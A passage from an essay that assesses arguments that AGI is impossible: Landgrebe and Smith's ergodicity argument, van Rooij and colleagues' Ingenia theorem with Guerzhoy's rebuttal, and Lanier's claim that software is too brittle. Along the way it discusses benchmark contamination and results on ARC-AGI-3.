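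R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from a distribution D.

A distribution specifies how likely each kind of case is. If the examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution D, the model's error on a large set of examples it did not train on will be close to the true risk. Under distribution shift, the examples come from one distribution, D₀, and the later cases from another, D₁, so the measured error estimates the risk under D₀ instead of the risk under D₁.

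A hypothetical spam filter misjudges 1% of ordinary messages and 40% of messages containing only a picture. If picture messages make up 10% of the test emails, the filter's error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If spammers then switch to pictures, and picture messages rise to 80% of the traffic, the unchanged filter's error rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 40% = 32.2%.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always produces shifts of this kind, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. They conclude that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour, and that good test results offer "no guarantee as to future performance".

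That is true, but they need to show that the model will fail, which is a much stronger claim. In their own gamble, someone who has seen only the first ten rounds has not seen fortunes as large or as small as those of round 100. A learner that memorised the early fortunes would predict the later ones badly, but one that worked out the two factors would predict them as well as anyone could, because the rule stays the same. So a model can cope with a shift if it has learned something that the shift doesn't change. The mathematics of risk doesn't rule this out for conversation, law or engineering.

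Before their book came out, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI requires mastery of dialogue, and that human dialogue varies so inexhaustibly that nobody could ever gather enough data to train a machine in it. They said that machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". One of their requirements was that a machine be able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the person having to make special allowances. Siri, Alexa and their rivals came nowhere near this in 2019, but today's chatbots do it routinely. Landgrebe and Smith can still point to conversations that go wrong, since they wrote of mastering dialogue "in its full generality", but their argument about data led them to expect far less progress than there has been.

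### Two theoretical objections

In the October essay, Landgrebe and Smith answer two arguments for the opposite conclusion. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved for neural networks. Consider a network with a single layer of hidden units,

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

where A, b and C contain the weights and σ is a fixed function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. Roughly speaking, each hidden unit adds a small bend, and enough small bends can follow any continuous curve. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems that some network must have it.

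Landgrebe and Smith make three points in reply. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. It covers a fixed, bounded region, while people face situations with no fixed bounds. It also assumes a stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem cannot show that AGI is possible. But their third point is weaker than it looks, because stability depends on what counts as the input. The right answer to "Can you help me?" varies much less once the input includes who is asking and what they have just said, as a language model's input does in the middle of a conversation.

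The other argument uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had in mind a quantum computer, since an ordinary one cannot do this for quantum systems in his strict sense. A brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over time t according to

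U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where H, the Hamiltonian, is a mathematical description of the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. So a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, which is correct. They add that a simulation needs H and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them. Nobody can measure all that. This is a convincing reason to think nobody will copy a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker reason to think nobody can build a machine that does a brain's work, because that work does not seem to depend on the exact state of the brain's particles. Two people can both find the mistake in a contract even though their brains differ in microscopic detail.

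Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history and could not predict an open environment. But a human brain can't predict an open environment either, and engineers design bridges without doing so. An exact simulation of a good engineer's brain, connected to a keyboard, would design bridges as well as the engineer does.

### What "impossible" means

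William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, wrote the most thorough criticism, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates two readings of the premise that nobody can model complex systems. It could mean that there are no known mathematical methods for doing so, or that there can never be any. The first might be true, but only the second makes AGI impossible.

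Landgrebe and Smith are committed to the second. They write that a solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics" and cite the halting problem as an example. Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable by assuming that a program could solve it and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They argue that many existing methods fail, and then rely on the judgment of physicists such as Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman that a sufficiently radical advance will not come. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says the advance would have to matter more than the invention of calculus and that "we are not holding our breath."

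That is a forecast about mathematicians. It may be right, but a discovery could overturn it, and Rapaport notes that nobody in a hunter-gatherer band could have imagined calculus. In the October essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind is capable of creating the necessary mathematics, but they do not prove it. Their forecast also depends on the limits of human mathematicians, at a time when AI systems have begun to produce major proofs.

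Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI may not need a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never been that reliable, and Rapaport suggests checking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He argues more generally that every model leaves things out, and that people and animals manage with partial knowledge because complete knowledge would overwhelm them. For example, a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly worse than one who watched the temperature.

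Landgrebe and Smith have denied that they demand perfection. They think we have no idea how to reproduce intelligence, even roughly. But in the October essay they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get most syntax right. This raises the question of how good a partial model has to be to do a lawyer's or a biologist's job. Their discussion of ergodicity does not answer it, because it does not mention any particular job or level of performance.

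### Power without a model of the brain

Even if nobody could model a brain, the argument would still need its fourth premise, that a machine can reproduce what a complex system does only by modelling it. Landgrebe and Smith support this premise by noting that illness and drugs can badly impair thinking through small disturbances to the brain's processes. They infer that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working.

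We can learn how brains produce intelligence by seeing what a drug disrupts, but this doesn't show that every intelligent system must work the same way. A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making the same comparison: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." OpenAI's designers did not need a model of Dana Moshkovitz's brain to build a system that found a proof she had sought for years.

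Landgrebe and Smith can correctly reply that the system still runs a mathematical model, made up of its billions of weights. But training finds those weights without anyone having to understand them, much as evolution produced brains without a model of anything. *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, also points out that we build things we don't understand all the time. The reviewer suggests that if intelligent systems are too complex to model, people may be able to build them without ever being able to guarantee that they are safe. This conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith's view that machines without a will are nothing to fear.

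### Novelty without preparation

People also learn from a past that differs from the future. A doctor trained on past patients may have to treat one with a new virus. If distribution shift made reliable learning impossible, people could not become competent either.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain is different because it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. If the phrase means without any earlier learning, the claim is false. A pilot who survives an emergency that no instructor foresaw draws on thousands of hours of flying, and a newborn baby could not do it. The pilot also draws on years of childhood learning and on a nervous system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years to cope with a changing world.

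"Without any preparation" may mean only that people can handle a particular situation they haven't met before. This is true and important, and people are often better at it than machines. But people could still have had a great deal of general preparation, which a machine can have too. Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why general preparation works for neurons but can never work for anything that runs on a computer.

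Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they must accept that if brains cope with novelty, some physical process does, and learning from a limited past can be enough to cope with an uncertain future. They can argue only that no training procedure will ever find a computable process that does the same. They might be right, but the general mathematics of non-ergodic systems can't settle this, because it applies to brains as well. The way to find out is to test machines on something new.

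### Leaked answers and broken tests

Landgrebe and Smith think the tests so far are nearly worthless. One problem they cite is contamination of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. If the tasks or their answers get into the training data, a model can score well by memorization. They also cite Goodhart's law, commonly understood to mean that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

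Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function with a specific name that was not in the description, so a correct repair would fail unless the model guessed the name.

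OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number.

So the distrust is justified, though leaked answers raise a model's score while broken tests that reject correct work lower it. The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to examine, and amounts to 82 problems, or about a sixth of the full set.

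Landgrebe and Smith then cite a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out. They attribute the gap between this and the older scores partly to contamination, though they acknowledge that the new tasks were also more difficult. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. If only about 70% of tasks were sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones, some of which had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass. The rise is too large for such flaws to explain fully, but the final score is not a precise measure of skill.

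Landgrebe and Smith call it a mistake to conclude that bad benchmarks vindicate their thesis, because a failed measurement does not prove that there was nothing to measure. They also acknowledge that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

### The test they asked for

In the October essay, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail evaluations that use non-ergodic data, keep that data out of training, renew it continuously and resist optimisation. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

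Taken literally, this claim was already false when Landgrebe and Smith wrote it. Most long sentences people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and the chatbot usually responds adequately. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situations, which one benchmark is designed to provide.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. To check that two games differed, they asked whether one short program could solve both. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the designers deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and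 different in kind.

Each level's score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human tester took and a is the number the AI took, with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. The often-quoted figure of 100% for humans therefore means that people can solve every game, not that every person does. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

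In March 2026 the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, a result that strongly supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the most common failure in slightly later models was to recognise what one action did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstand the game as a whole.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted set-up it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It kept track of objects and rules by writing notes in its own compact algebra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% on 17 November, again in an adapted set-up. For the standard set-up, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3%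 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when a game runs long. Neither includes any hints about the games. ARC Prize prefers the standard version for comparing companies and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. That is reasonable, but human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapted score is a fair measure of whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar game. Even 70.3% is far more than one would expect of a machine that could handle only what its training data contained.

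This test meets some of Landgrebe and Smith's conditions but not others. The private games were held out of training, apart from a small risk of leaks when testers send them to a company's servers. They were also new to the models in the same sense that they were new to the human players. But the collection hasn't changed since March, so it is not continuously renewed, and it isn't non-ergodic in their sense. ARC Prize writes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

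Nobody outside the companies can be sure that the test resisted optimisation. The Foundation suspects that developers beat the two earlier versions partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code while solving one of them, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. A company could also generate thousands of games like those in the new test. Training on them would help a model with the format and common kinds of rule, but the model would still have to work out what each private game required. ARC Prize's table also gives Landgrebe and Smith some support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, scored 78.1% on the second version of the benchmark and only 5.81% on the third, so skill at one kind of puzzle does not automatically carry over to another.

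ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't refute the claim that machines will fail in the open world, but it does refute Landgrebe and Smith's reason for expecting failure, because the best models worked out rules and goals that nobody had shown them. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about open-ended work.

Landgrebe and Smith have also made their prediction difficult to test. They are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliable performance under changing conditions without becoming a target for developers. A failure on a new test supports their view, and they can attribute a pass to developers having prepared for it. A high score on the day a new kind of test comes out would be harder to dismiss, since nobody would have had time to prepare. The best evidence on their side is that the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%. But machines reached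 human-level play within about six months. If that pattern continues, machines will fail at each new kind of problem at first and solve it later.

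## Van Rooij and colleagues: a proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith claimed a mathematical impossibility without proving one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, offers a proof. The first author, Iris van Rooij, is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The group concedes more than most earlier critics did. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so in principle some program could behave as people do. They also give an imaginary engineer perfect data about human behaviour, which removes the problem of distribution shift. They argue that finding the program would still take far too long.

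### Searches that grow too fast

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a typical hard search in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300.

A smaller version of the problem shows how the work grows. Suppose a computer can check a billion groups a second, and it must find out whether some group of half the guests at a party all know one another.

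| People at the party | Groups to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | about 140 billion | about 2 minutes |
| 60 | about 10¹⁷ | almost 4 years |
| 100 | about 10²⁹ | about 3 trillion years |

Checking a proposed answer is easy by comparison. If someone names 50 of the 100 guests, the computer has to look up only 1,225 pairs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ for some fixed c. Theorists call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, and P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems.

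A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The party problem and thousands of others are NP-hard. No one knows whether any of them has a fast method, which is the P versus NP question. Fortnow, like most experts, believes that none does.

### The engineer's task

Van Rooij and colleagues call their engineer Dr. Ingenia. Her data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and s is n digits long. The pairs come from a distribution D, which represents how people behave. They call her problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows.

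**Given:** a number K and a way of drawing samples from D.

**Find:** a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), and δ(n) allows for bad luck in the samples. Both can be very small, provided they don't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

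This is a very weak requirement. If a quarter of all behaviours pass as human in each situation, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 25.0001% of the time.

The paper makes her job easier in other ways too. Her samples are unbiased and free of errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who work with messy data from the internet.

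### The proof

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It involves strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a length limit k. Someone promises that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program no longer than k gives the right label every time, or
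- no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to say which, and Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this is NP-hard.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method M that solved AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
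2. Run M on some samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best result. If it is clearly above 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M must beat the coin toss in at least a fraction δ of its runs, so a small multiple of 1/δ runs will almost certainly include a success. Roughly 1/ε² test samples are enough to detect a margin of ε. Both numbers are polynomial in n, so the procedure is fast. If no short program beats chance, M cannot return one, and the answer is again correct. M would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

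The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP. The assumption has to cover randomised algorithms because Hirahara's reduction and the procedure above both use randomness. This is formally a little stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, although most theorists expect the two to be equivalent. The paper goes slightly too far in saying without qualification that no tractable method can exist, though nearly every expert accepts the assumption.

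### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted a different assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₅". Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero.

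OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found another such algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

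The Ingenia theorem still holds, because neither Hirahara's result nor the reduction uses ETH. The new running time is still far from polynomial, so the algorithm doesn't change what NP-hardness implies. It also gives no faster method for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. The algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

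We can now infer less about the running time of an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take "astronomical" resources and that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many" situations. NP-hardness alone doesn't give such figures. It implies, on the usual assumption, that the running time outgrows every polynomial. The function n^(log₂ n) also does so, but at n = 100 it comes to about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or five and a half hours at a billion steps a second, while 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 40 trillion years. Theorists used ETH to argue that certain NP-hard problems required close to exponential time. Estimating how long Dr. Ingenia's task would take now requires another assumption.

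### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues use a theorem about a mathematical problem called AI-by-Learning to argue that building real AI systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any system companies produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a mind. By human-level AI they mean AGI as general as human thought, able to use any belief to solve any new problem. They say the same of single capacities, such as language and reasoning, because each of these must also handle an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, they argue, because if the pieces and their assembly were both tractable, the whole would be too.

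Van Rooij and colleagues argue partly against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable method that is certain to find AGI. That is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty. But explorers and chemists often find things without a method that guarantees success, so the lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to expect failure.

The conclusion also extends a result about human-like behaviour to human-level ability. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a person might do. A superhuman chess program could fail her test because it would often choose moves that a person would not. Powerful AI has to do intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but it doesn't have to imitate them, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

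Van Rooij and colleagues also write that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", which was to do slightly better than chance. For language, this is wrong on any ordinary test. A model choosing at random among 100,000 fragments of text would correctly guess the next one in a human-written sentence once in 100,000 tries. Language models do so thousands of times more often. The theorem concerns growth as n increases, so success at one size proves little against it, but for the same reason the theorem cannot show that any particular system fails.

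They were also confident that performance "cannot scale up". Since then, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of paid freelance projects, has risen steeply. They attribute impressive results to weak testing, and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Weak testing is sometimes the explanation, as the trouble with programming benchmarks showed. But the freelance test uses clients' demanding standard, and the theorem gives no independent reason to think the scores are an illusion.

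### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more basic problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The reduction needs the broader sense because it feeds Hirahara's artificial strings to the learning method. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and it leaves open whether a fast method can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

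Guerzhoy shows that the difference matters by replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The proof still works, since all it assumes about D is that sampling is fast. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. By the same reasoning, learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones would also be intractable.

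Some distributions are unlearnable in practice. If a computer labels each string with a good cipher and keeps the key secret, a learner can study millions of examples and still do no better than chance. The theorem has to cover such cases. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. A learner can use that order if it has a suitable inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some patterns over others before seeing data. For example, one kind of neural network learns well from photographs because its structure suits the way natural images are built from smaller parts. No bias helps with every distribution, but an engineer needs only one that suits human behaviour.

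Defenders of the proof could say that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easy if the data include what people write down along the way, and becomes artificial if they don't. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine doesn't need that ability to count as intelligent. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and programs for many of the algorithms they do use already exist and could be in the training data.

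Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then show that this distribution, or some interesting part of it, is hard to learn. He thinks both steps face fundamental barriers. The first would itself be a remarkable achievement, since psychologists have nothing close to such a description.

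Van Rooij and Olivia Guest, the paper's second author, have kept to their conclusion. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they again call AI systems decoys and tell psychologists to recognise that "AI systems cannot scale". That advice depends on a fact about human behaviour that is not part of the Ingenia theorem.

### Hard cases and typical cases

Guerzhoy's objection reflects a general point about NP-hardness, which is that it describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every instance, but most of the instances people care about may still be easy. For example, a computer can always quickly solve a SAT problem in which every condition has only two variables. Engineers also use SAT solvers to check chip designs with millions of variables. These programs learn from each dead end which combinations to avoid. They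 are extremely slow in the worst case, yet Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the October algorithm will never beat them. He also thinks P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

The gap between worst and typical cases is especially hard to close for learning, because a learner faces random samples and is naturally judged by how it does on average. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes this as the long-recognised reason why researchers have struggled to derive the difficulty of statistical problems from NP-hardness. Nobody has ruled out that NP-hard problems have some very hard instances but are easy on average, a scenario theorists call Heuristica.

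Hirahara's paper also shows that the difficulty in Perfect-vs-Chance comes from deciding whether a short program could express a rule that fits the labels. He notes that finding some rule that fits is easy with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. Writing that rule out in full takes about n bits, one for each position in the string. The instances are therefore hard only if the limit K is below roughly n, so that the whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

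Real systems are far from that limit. A language model's weights take up thousands of times more memory than the longest text it can read at once. With that much memory, Dr. Ingenia could store the full rule and easily solve Hirahara's instances. She would still fail on other instances, because standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some functions are hard to learn even with long programs. These functions again resemble ciphers, however, and proving the same thing from NP-hardness is an open problem with known obstacles.

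### Children and evolution

A child faces a problem very like AI-by-Learning. She sees noisy examples of how people behave in a limited number of situations, and within about twenty years she behaves like a person in situations she has never met. If the theorem showed that no fast method can learn human behaviour from examples, it would also show that children can't learn it that way.

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish between running a mind and creating one. They allow that everything human minds do may be tractable, but say their result would still hold. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the assumption that human cognition is tractable the "tractable cognition thesis", describes it as common in cognitive science, and traces it partly to van Rooij's own earlier work. The thesis rests on the idea that people have limited brains and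 limited time, so their abilities must work within those limits. On this view, learning from other people is tractable for a child because she starts with a human brain, which Dr. Ingenia has to find.

But the theorem lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, including one that starts with everything a newborn has. Much of this is encoded in the genome, which would fit in about 750 megabytes. It gives a child an inductive bias in Guerzhoy's sense, which works because human behaviour is not arbitrary. So a good enough bias makes the task feasible, but whether engineers can find one remains an open question.

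Evolution produced human intelligence. Van Rooij and Guest stress that engineers build AI systems in months or years, not over eons, which suggests that evolution succeeded because it had so much more time. But time alone can't explain its success. If evolution had tried 10⁴⁰ organisms at random, it could have settled only about 133 yes-or-no choices, since 2¹³³ is about 10⁴⁰, and a brain involves vastly more. Evolution must have built on partial successes, as neural network training also does.

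Van Rooij and colleagues would do better to answer that evolution had no target. Dr. Ingenia has to match a particular pattern of behaviour, whereas evolution could have produced any intelligent species and happened to produce humans. This explains why the theorem is no obstacle to evolution, but for the same reason it is no obstacle to powerful AI, since a machine can do a lawyer's work well without behaving like a human lawyer.

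## Lanier and Parnas: the claim that software is too unwieldy

Programmers often complain that software gets harder to manage as it grows, and for that reason some have doubted that anyone will build a superintelligent machine. The best known of these doubters is Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist and musician who pioneered virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argued from experience, whereas van Rooij and colleagues later published a theorem. He was writing for colleagues who expected computers to overtake people by about 2020, and he complained that they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash.

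### Faster chips and bloated programs

Lanier's colleagues relied on Moore's law, the trend by which computers of a given price became about twice as fast every year and a half. Thirty years contain twenty such doublings, which multiply speed by 2²⁰, or about a million. Lanier accepted that a cheap computer a million times faster than his own might go on sale by about 2030, but he didn't think speed would be enough. His argument runs roughly like this:

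1. Hardware improves exponentially, but software does not.
2. Large programs are brittle, and old code weighs them down.
3. The work a program has to do usually grows faster than the amount of data it handles.
4. The parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much.
5. Therefore faster chips will not by themselves produce superintelligent machines.

Lanier called software brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, meaning that a small error tends to make it fail completely instead of getting slightly worse. One wrong character can stop a program from running. Old code makes the problem worse because newer programs depend on it, and pieces written for different purposes clash in ways that are hard to track down. Programmers could make later work easier by planning ahead, but Lanier thought Moore's law left them too little time because companies rushed out new versions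 for each generation of chips.

His example of growing work was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 this took about an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was faster in every respect, but the program had to run overnight. One reason is that the work can grow faster than the data. If it grows as the square of the data, and both the data and the computer's speed increase a hundredfold, the job takes 100²/100 = 100 times as long. Another reason is that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections through which computers read disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much and its connection is 12 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes about eight times as long, so a one-hour job would take about eight hours.

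The example is now dated. Faster drives removed most of that bottleneck, and search programs now update their indexes when a file changes instead of rebuilding them from scratch. But part of the improvement came from better methods, and Lanier had never denied that a better method could help.

Lanier's argument about change was that, in every example he knew, a software layer that could change fast couldn't change much. Computers have layers that change slowly, such as the operating system, and faster ones that run on top, such as web pages. A programmer can write a small program for a web page quickly, but it will look much like all the others. Lanier compared this to germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore rejected the hope that a neural network running on Linux, a widely used operating system, would grow until it had a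 moment of insight and rewrote the system beneath it.

Lanier expected "a planet of helpdesks" if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre. He thought almost everyone would be busy maintaining computers.

Lanier did not claim to have a proof. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something in its nature, and he thought this was the most important question about humanity's future if his colleagues' forecasts were at all credible. He saw some support for the second answer in the fact that evolution has always been slow, but he called that support metaphorical. He doubted only that faster chips would overcome the problem "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". His argument is therefore not strictly an impossibility argument, since a new discovery could remove the obstacle.

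### Kurzweil and Raymond reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whom Lanier had criticised by name, accused him in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) of "engineer's pessimism", which means judging a field's prospects by the difficulties of one's current work. His example was the human genome. Biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many did not believe that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle, pointing out that programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care very rarely break down. He added that software was improving. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that knew 1,000 words, while in 2001 a much more accurate one with 100,000 words cost $50.

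Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and processors' value for money about every year. These figures lend considerable support to Lanier's claim. Over thirty years, programmers would become 2⁵, or 32, times as productive, while processors' value for money would increase by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. If people had to write an intelligent program by hand, their productivity would fall further and further behind improvements in the hardware.

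Kurzweil therefore proposed to get the software by copying the methods of the human brain, region by region. He expected the necessary hardware by 2020 and the software by around 2030. He also mentioned that "self-organizing methods such as neural nets" can make a system more complex without making it brittle. That remark has proved more important than his main plan. Nobody yet has a detailed model of every region of the brain, and companies built the AI of 2026 mostly by training neural networks on text.

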